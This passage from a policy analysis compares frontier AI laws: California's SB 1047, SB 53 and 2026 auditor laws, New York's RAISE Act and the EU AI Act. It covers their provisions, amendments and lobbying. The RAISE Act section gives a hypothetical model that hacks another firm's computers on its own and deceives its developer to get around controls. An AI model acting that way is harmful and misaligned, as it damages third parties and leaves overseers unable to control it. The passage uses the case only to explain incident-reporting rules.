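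Wiener refused some of Anthropic's other requests. The company wanted 15 days to report incidents, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. California later adopted the 15-day deadline in SB 53. The bill also kept the identity checks on computing customers and a general category for other harms of similar severity. In August, Anthropic told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and the company's proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

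Anthropic would have had to obey the law, so it had an interest in a less strict one. Its lobbying is still some evidence against the idea that framing AI as a catastrophic risk protects strict provisions, because the company described the danger in much the same terms as the bill's sponsors and used that description to argue for giving the state fewer powers.

### How much of the dispute was about catastrophe

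The debate was partly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe soon. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of severe risks from the next generation of AI and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. The privacy committee considered it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, an existing model, could cause a critical harm.

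Someone who believed that AI might help terrorists build a weapon could still have agreed with most of the recorded objections. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague requirements, harsh penalties and liability for other people's misuse. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers by treating models built on theirs more leniently than new ones. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta claimed that the bill would make AI "less safe", endanger open models and rely on "standards that do not exist". OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, according to ThePrint.

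The U.S. Chamber of Commerce came closer to disputing the urgency in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling the requirements "premature", but it acknowledged a role for government in reducing AI's risks. By June, the registered opponents included associations of fuel retailers and land title companies, whose members were unlikely to spend $100 million training a model. Their opposition probably had more to do with business regulation in general than with biological weapons.

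Opposition grew even as the bill became weaker. Only one senator voted against it in May, while the final version passed the Senate 30–9 and the Assembly 48–16, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Prominent Democrats in Washington also opposed it. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill by the time it reached Newsom, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

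### Frame, threshold or burden?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. He thought a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". These objections imply that the bill covered too few models and regulated too many uses of the ones it covered.

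Newsom did not openly reject the catastrophe frame. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But his second objection, about where a system is deployed, is better suited to other harms. Asking about deployment makes sense for software that screens tenants or job applicants, which Colorado's 2024 act covers. It is less useful for a general chatbot that could explain how to make a pathogen, since the danger is the same whether the user reaches the chatbot through a hospital or a homework app.

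Newsom objected most explicitly to the threshold, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, so regulating by size was not enough on its own to make him veto a bill. The Assembly's changes had also strengthened this objection. The February text would have covered some smaller models with similar general performance, though not necessarily specialized ones, but Wiener had removed that clause to reassure start-ups. Newsom wanted an adaptable law, and the enrolled bill let an agency update the number of operations every year, but not lower the $100 million minimum.

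The burden on companies is the explanation that best fits both Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 a year later. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but relied mainly on disclosure, in contrast to what Anthropic called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Newsom could also have changed his mind about thresholds between the two decisions.

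The sponsors had answered Newsom's complaint about size before he made it. Wiener argued that the companies training the largest models could afford precautions that would be unreasonable for a small developer. Encode Justice, another sponsor, stressed that models above the threshold did not yet publicly exist, so the law would prepare for future systems and leave current ones alone. On this view, the size limit kept the bill from burdening everyone else. Critics thought the bill was aimed at the wrong thing altogether. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that it "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". This objection is close to Newsom's second reason and to the "precision regulation" that IBM had requested in the Senate hearings of 2023.

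The resemblance doesn't prove that lobbyists persuaded Newsom. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz refused to believe that Newsom really found the bill too narrow, and noted that the governor had faced heavy lobbying. That suspicion is reasonable, since a governor worried about small models could have asked for a broader bill, but the veto message isn't enough to establish Newsom's motive.

### What the veto reveals about single provisions

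Newsom had to accept or reject the bill as a whole. Suppose a governor values its safety protocols at +2, its incident reports at +1, its audits at −1 and its liability rules at −4. The total is −2, so the governor vetoes all four provisions, including the two he or she would have accepted on their own. A record of outcomes would list all four as deleted, without distinguishing the provisions the governor favored from the liability rules that led to the veto.

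Newsom's veto message reveals only a little about which provisions he objected to. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", which suggests he would have accepted some version of that duty. He did not mention audits, incident reports, shutdown or identity checks for computing customers. His veto of SB 7 the following year was more informative because he named the provisions he objected to.

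The amendments are better evidence, since each one changed a particular duty and left the rest of the bill in place. Even so, the threat of a veto may have shaped some of them. MultiState reported in June that Newsom had just warned against overregulating AI in a speech, without taking a position on SB 1047. Wiener may therefore have given up the Frontier Model Division partly to avoid a veto. The audit duty survived every round of amendments, perhaps because its opponents had come to accept it or because they expected Newsom to veto the bill.

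## California SB 53 and the 2026 audit laws: transparency first, auditors later

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and commissioned an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise him. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53, a narrower bill that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. A year later, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

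### The working group's diagnosis

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the working group. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, but the group took catastrophic risks seriously. Sen. Scott Wiener's office quoted the group as writing that evidence of AI helping novices with weapons, and of possible loss of control, had grown even since its March 2025 draft.

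The group emphasized that developers know far more about their models' dangers than anyone else, and it compared this with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. If the main problem is that outsiders cannot see the risks, an obvious first step is to make companies disclose them. In Entman's terms, the feared harm stayed the same, but the diagnosis and the remedy changed.

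Disclosure also suited a governor who wanted evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, quotes an international report led by Yoshua Bengio on the dilemma that early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. Mandatory disclosure imposes a relatively small burden if the danger proves small, and helps to reveal the danger if it is real. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, described such requirements to San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy".

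The group called its approach "trust but verify". For verification, it wanted outsiders to assess the risks, because developers can disclose only what they know. It also recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and suggested that legislators consider broader whistleblower protections. Transformer noted that the group had avoided any serious discussion of legal liability, the most controversial part of SB 1047.

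### Added in July, gone by September

The Senate voted 37–0 for an early version of SB 53. By 8 July, the bill required companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety protocol and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The Assembly privacy committee approved it 9–0 on 16 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee also made the bill much stricter, with Wiener's agreement.

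Under the committee's amendments, a developer had 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority about an incident that posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The committee lowered the bar for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 "seems like a lot".

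From 2030, every large developer would also need an annual audit. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The committee's staff argued that letting companies check their own compliance would be like letting students grade their own exams. They chose 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

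A July amendment limited the bill's duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a threshold Anthropic had mentioned earlier that month when describing its own proposal for transparency rules.

The bill then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in private, and came out weaker on 29 August. Transformer reports that the audit duty was deleted that same week and the revenue threshold was raised to $500 million. Dozens of further changes followed on 5 September.

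Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who was involved in individual edits, and why, a spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". Lobbying is a plausible reason the audits were dropped, but nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing them.

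The Assembly passed the final text 57–7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day.

### Less burden, and also less information

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with two versions of SB 53. The final column is based on a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), which covers the 5 September text.

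| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, 16 July 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute | Developers over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in revenue | Developers over 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same, from a shorter list of causes |
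| Safety plan | Published, with a duty to take reasonable care | Published "in specific detail" and followed | Published in less detail and followed |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a summary of risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Disclosure of whether it exists | No specific rule |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Same |
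| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Third-party audit | Annual, from 2026 | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
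| Who can change the law's scope | A state agency | The attorney general | The legislature, on a department's advice |
| Identity checks on computing customers | Required | None | None |

SB 53's central definition still describes catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, so legislators kept the catastrophe frame and added the working group's concern with transparency. That addition may explain the law's weaker duties, or legislators may simply have wanted to burden companies less.

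Several of SB 53's differences from SB 1047 fit both explanations. The ban on dangerous releases, the shutdown switch requirement and the identity checks on computing customers would all have restricted companies but given the public little information. A legislature might have dropped them because it saw missing information as the main problem or because it wanted a cheaper law.

The changes between July and September are more informative, because many of them reduced the information that reaches the state or the public. Legislators deleted the audits, even though the working group's reasoning supported them, and the report that a company would have sent when a model first crossed a danger threshold. They also replaced public assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of models with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. If legislators had been guided by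 a concern with transparency, they would have kept these provisions. The burden on companies, or companies' wish for secrecy, explains the cuts better.

The duty to report theft, for example, is narrower in the final law. Woodside pointed out that someone with full control of a model's weights can train away its safeguards. Suppose thieves copy the weights in March and use the model in an attack that injures people in October. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. The final law requires no report until the injuries in October, when a warning is much less useful.

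Secrecy can also serve safety. Trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries sent to the state, and the working group had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. These concerns could justify keeping some reports confidential, but not ending audits, because the July text already kept audit results out of public records.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the deletion of the audit duty to framing. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "light-touch" and focused on transparency. In September it used almost the same description, calling the bill "very light-touch". Wiener's emphasis did shift a little. His July statement to the committee cited hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, while his September statement opened with California's leadership in AI innovation. But the committee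 printed the September statement after the audit duty had been deleted, so it is poor evidence that a new emphasis caused the deletion.

### What the penalty cap applies to

The final law lowered the maximum penalty for the worst violations from $10 million to $1 million but raised it for minor ones. The July text reserved the $10 million maximum for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. A company that unknowingly published a harmless document late would have faced at most $10,000, and would have had 30 days to fix the problem first. The final law sets a single cap of $1 million, with the amount depending on the violation's severity. Trade groups complained that a paperwork error could cost $1 million.

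San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million penalty for an event that killed 50 people works out to $20,000 per life. The comparison shows how small the cap is, but a company owes the penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, rather than for causing deaths. One disaster could involve several such violations, or none if the company had followed a weak framework. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a first violation that caused harm could have cost $10 million for a model with $100 million in training compute.

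The final law also gives the state less power to check what companies publish. Companies can redact trade secrets if they explain why and keep the full text for five years, but San Francisco Public Press reports that officials have no authority to review the redacted parts. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked to see them. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on employees, who are protected when they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. The last amendments removed this protection for outside testers and auditors. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company.

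### A revenue test that critics called unsafe

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups offered to drop their opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended it. They objected in part that the bill covered too few developers. They argued that small companies could build dangerous models too, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The working group had used the same example and cautioned against judging developers by general measures of size. Legislators departed from that advice by adopting a revenue threshold, which they then raised fivefold. For example, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish basic facts before release, such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents, but it does not have to publish how it tested whether the model could help someone build a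 biological weapon.

The trade groups may have been sincerely concerned about small developers, but they also wanted lower penalties, 60 days to correct violations and more protection for trade secrets. Like Anthropic in 2024, they accepted that AI could be dangerous and asked for weaker duties.

Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. It told legislators that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and would stop them from cutting back their safety programs to compete. That is a reasonable argument for a law, but it also suggests that SB 53's duties survived partly because they required little beyond what the leading companies were already doing. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with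 a US federal agency.

### Registering auditors in 2026

Bauer-Kahan had already introduced AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors, in February 2025. FastDemocracy's *AB 1405* (2025) records that the Assembly passed it in June but a Senate committee held it on 29 August, the same day SB 53 came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee. Cost may have been a reason, since the responsible agency estimated it at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

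Legislators passed a revised AB 1405 and McNerney's SB 813 in 2026, and Newsom signed both on 9 September. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0.

Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors can sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry.

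Legislators loosened the bill's rules on auditor independence before passing it. According to the version summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final summary describes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, along with a general rule against conflicts of interest. The 12-month wait would have reduced the temptation for auditors to be lenient with a company they hoped to join.

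SB 813 creates a more specialized status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. These organizations can accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the companies cannot control them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

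### From legal protection to voluntary assessment

SB 813 originally tied safety certification to legal protection for AI developers. The 2025 text summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models as safe. In injury lawsuits, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given companies a strong incentive to seek certification, while making it harder for injured people to prove their cases.

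Legislators removed that presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. Legislators also dropped a planned state commission on AI standards and gave its remaining work to the existing agency, much as Wiener dropped SB 1047's Frontier Model Division in 2024.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire a verification organization or undergo a covered audit, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without obliging companies to use them. Neither law restores the audit duty deleted from SB 53, although a CBS News headline described the two as "requiring independent audits". Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that mandates annual independent audits for major frontier developers (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party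 AI auditors*, 2026).

Sen. Jerry McNerney described AI's dangers in stronger terms than SB 813, the law he sponsored. In a statement on the signing, his office quoted him as saying that advanced AI systems "pose real threats to humanity", but described SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". Another release from his office listed harm to children, bias, fraud and job losses among AI's risks. Newsom referred to concerns raised by "recent incidents". Such warnings may have helped the laws pass, but the laws did not make the audits compulsory.

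### Why OpenAI and software companies disagreed

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and called on Congress to adopt national "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. OpenAI had practical reasons to accept the California laws. They don't require it to be audited, and they let engineers from AI companies help develop the standards. SB 813 also tells the agency to accept, where practicable, audits companies have already obtained under similar rules, so a developer that must pay for an audit in Illinois could benefit from reusing the report in California. These advantages may not be why OpenAI backed the laws, but they make its support weak evidence that it would welcome a compulsory state audit.

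The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both bills. It argued that they "put the cart before the horse" because national and international standards were still developing, and that separate California rules would add to a patchwork. The association's members sell products to businesses in every sector. The new laws cover audits of any AI system, while SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models. A company that makes hiring software might reasonably worry that customers or courts would come to expect an audit even though the law does not require one.

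The argument about immature standards is partly circular. Few firms will train specialist auditors while hardly anyone has to buy an audit, and legislators are reluctant to require audits while there are few auditors. In July 2025, the privacy committee responded by setting a 2030 start date for compulsory audits, far enough ahead for the market to grow. That requirement was later deleted, but the 2026 laws provide for criteria in 2028 and a registry in 2029, just before it would have taken effect. If legislators try to restore it, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the work. Until then, California's new auditors will depend on frontier developers that want an audit or need one under another state's law.

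## New York's RAISE Act: what changed between passage and the final law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a frontier AI bill, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with text from SB 53. The deal removed a ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also left New York with some duties stricter than California's.

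### The bill both chambers passed

Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, sponsored the bill. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The definition also covered smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if their training had cost more than $5 million.

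Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. State officials could read any parts of the protocol the developer withheld from the public. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

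The strictest provision barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included a company's own use of its model for anything except development, evaluation or legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to a model that the company never sold.

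The sponsors mainly presented AI as a catastrophic risk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores called AI "one of the most promising and dangerous technologies humans have ever developed". When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes's office said its purpose was to prevent "widespread harm and destruction" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). Gounardes compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags, which made the bill sound like ordinary product safety. He also said the bill would let AI flourish, so innovation was a secondary theme from early on.

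### The audit disappeared before the vote

Bores's memo said AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill lost the third-party review and the employee protection before it passed. An earlier version published by the New York State Senate required an annual independent audit and protected whistleblowers. According to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025), both chambers passed the bill on 12 June in the version printed on 9 June, which contains neither requirement.

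Bores's office told MultiState that state labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. That explanation does not apply to the audit. The same revision made it harder to hold a developer responsible for other people's attacks. The earlier version required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The new one held the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

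The passed text shows that the legislature had already removed the audit and whistleblower duties before Governor Hochul negotiated her amendments. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead attributes their loss to those amendments. Hochul may have influenced the cuts informally, but they were not part of the December deal.

### How a New York governor can rewrite a bill

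Legislators did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December. A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders. The governor signs the bill as passed, and the leaders then introduce a second bill containing the agreed changes.

This gives the governor more power than one who can only sign or veto a bill. Newsom had to sign or veto SB 1047 as a whole, while Hochul could keep the provisions she liked and demand changes to the rest. Sponsors who would prefer a weak law to none have little reason to refuse. The full legislature votes on the changes only after its leaders have agreed to them.

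Hochul first proposed replacing the bill's text with that of SB 53, almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. The sponsors held out and won back several provisions, presumably because a veto would have hurt Hochul too. She was criticizing the federal government for failing to regulate AI, and a veto would have left her without an AI law of her own.

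She signed the original bill on 19 December. The second bill passed the legislature on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March. The stricter act therefore seems to have been formally in force for eight days before the amendment postponed it.

### What the amendments changed

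The table compares the passed bill with the law that takes effect in 2027, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Law from 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | None | Deleted |
| Third-party audit | None | None | Deleted before passage |
| Safety plan | Published; officials can see redacted parts | Published; officials have no stated right to see redacted parts | Rewritten, with less access |
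| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results | Weakened, with publication added |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Kept, with a shorter deadline added |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable only after death or injury | Weakened |
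| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 FLOP | Widened in one way, narrowed in another |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Replaced |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Moved |
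| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | Postponed |

The final law replaces the release ban with a requirement that large developers publish and follow a framework describing how they decide whether a model is safe to deploy. A company that promises in its framework not to release models above a certain danger level must keep that promise, but it can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

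The 72-hour reporting deadline survived, but it now applies to fewer incidents. Suppose a model that a company uses to write software breaks into another firm's computers on its own and copies files, but hurts nobody. The bill as passed would probably have required a report, because no user had asked for this behavior and it suggested a greater risk of serious crime by the model. Under the final law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The company would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, other than in a test designed to provoke such deception, and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

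The amendments similarly reopened a loophole, also found in California's law, for stolen model weights. In autumn 2025, before the amendments, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, told San Francisco Public Press that stolen weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" and that New York's bill closed the loophole.

The effects of the new scope test are more mixed. Dropping the $100 million cost test closes the gap Mowshowitz had pointed out in SB 1047, because the law now covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, however little the training cost. But the final law leaves out distilled models. At the price quoted in the SB 1047 debate, a distilled model that cost $6 million to train would have used about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, far below the final threshold. The passed bill would have covered that model if its developer had spent enough on frontier models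 overall.

The switch from spending to revenue matters more for companies funded by investors rather than sales. Under the passed bill, a start-up with little revenue that had spent $300 million training a model would have had every duty, including the release ban. Under the final law, it has only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, so the start-up has a 72-hour deadline but no specified fine for missing it.

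### Hochul's reasons

Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). This is a fair criticism of the release ban. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so a developer would have had to guess how a court would judge its model. But the objection does not explain why she also cut the penalties by 90 percent, since those were already specific. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that she wanted a flat $1 million maximum, which is California's figure.

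Consistency with California explains more of the changes. Hochul's press release, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), presented the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Technology lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws to give the industry certainty, and the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

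The consistency argument is weaker than it sounds. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, so companies could have complied with both laws by meeting a stricter New York standard. The argument favored California's weaker duties mainly because California's law was already in place. If Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in June, the same argument would have been a reason for California to copy New York.

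On the day Newsom signed California's SB 53, the sponsors themselves used it to press Hochul to act, calling it "pro-safety and pro-innovation" in the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* (2025). That probably made it harder for them to reject SB 53's text as inadequate when she offered it.

Competitiveness was a smaller part of Hochul's public case. Her approval message and press release focused on specificity, transparency and a common standard, not on a race with China or the risk of companies leaving New York. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

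### Where New York is stricter than California

The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting ordinary critical incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York developers must also report when they have a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million, three times California's maximum.

New York's financial regulator has powers that no California agency has under SB 53. Its new office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting duties, such as requiring companies to submit their safety frameworks or provide more information after an incident. These rules could restore some of what the amendments removed. The state will charge large developers for the office's costs, which avoids the public spending objection that often threatens new regulators.

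Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

In a smaller change, New York's law requires companies to describe "in detail" in their safety frameworks how they handle risks, while California's requires them to describe how they approach risks. New York's wording gives officials slightly better grounds for rejecting a vague plan.

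Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Gounardes's claim was defensible for incident reporting and penalties, but the RAISE Act lacks California's protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also notes that New York exempts university research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The geographical limit may help the law survive a constitutional challenge based on interstate commerce.

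### The same frame, a different law

The sponsors described the danger in much the same way throughout. On the day of the signing, Gounardes's office still emphasized bioweapons and automated crime, alongside support for innovation (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). By then the bill no longer required an audit, and the sponsors had agreed to drop the release ban. This is strong evidence against the idea that strict provisions fail because their sponsors stop talking about catastrophe.

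The final law added findings, which the passed bill lacked. They open with New York's leadership in AI innovation and mention catastrophic risks only in the seventh finding. They also list wildfire forecasting and prevention among AI's benefits for New Yorkers, a sign of how closely the drafters followed California's text. The findings and the weaker duties arrived in the same document, and both came largely from SB 53, so comparing the two New York texts alone does not show that the new framing weakened the bill.

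Framing could still have mattered when the bill reached Governor Hochul, who could veto it. She presented the problem as unclear and inconsistent regulation. However, her complaint about specificity does not explain the lower penalties, and she could have used the argument for consistency to justify whatever California had enacted. Her bargaining power and the availability of California's law as a model explain the changes at least as well.

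The sponsors also used the same frame to defend both the release ban and the 72-hour deadline, but only the deadline survived. The likely cost to companies explains that difference better than the frame does. Reporting an incident quickly takes some staff time, whereas a release ban could keep a company from selling a model it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

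## The EU AI Act: from product safety and rights to systemic risk and competitiveness

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the level used by California and New York. The first draft had no threshold. Negotiators added one in late 2023, while France, Germany and Italy were warning that strict rules for AI models would hurt European companies. By 2026, competitiveness had become the EU's main public reason for amending the act. Legislators then postponed or weakened many duties that protect people's rights, but left the duties for the most powerful models almost unchanged.

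### Products and rights in the 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. The proposal set separate rules for unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The high-risk category combined product safety with fundamental rights. AI counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as a lift or a medical device. It also counted if it was intended for use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, policing and border control, where a faulty decision could violate someone's rights.

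A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. It would also have to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days. Most companies would judge their own compliance, since the proposal required outside checks mainly for biometric systems and for products that already needed them. Europe's technological leadership was a secondary aim of the proposal.

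These duties depended on a system's purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. One customer may use it to write advertisements and another to rank job applicants. Under the 2021 text, the company ranking applicants could take on the high-risk duties while the model's developer had none. A compute threshold, which ignores how a model is used, would have made little sense in this scheme.

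### General-purpose models before and after ChatGPT

The Council began drafting rules for general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the release cannot explain why the Council added the subject to the act. Slovenia drafted an article on it while chairing the Council's work in late 2021, and France proposed specific duties in May 2022. National governments agreed the Council's position on the act, including its text on general-purpose AI, six days after ChatGPT's release.

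The Council kept the product-safety approach. Companies offering general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted those requirements. A company could avoid this by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

ChatGPT probably had more effect on Parliament. In March 2023, a widely signed open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The next month, members of Parliament working on the act responded by promising rules designed for "foundation models", large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's position of 14 June required developers of all such models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

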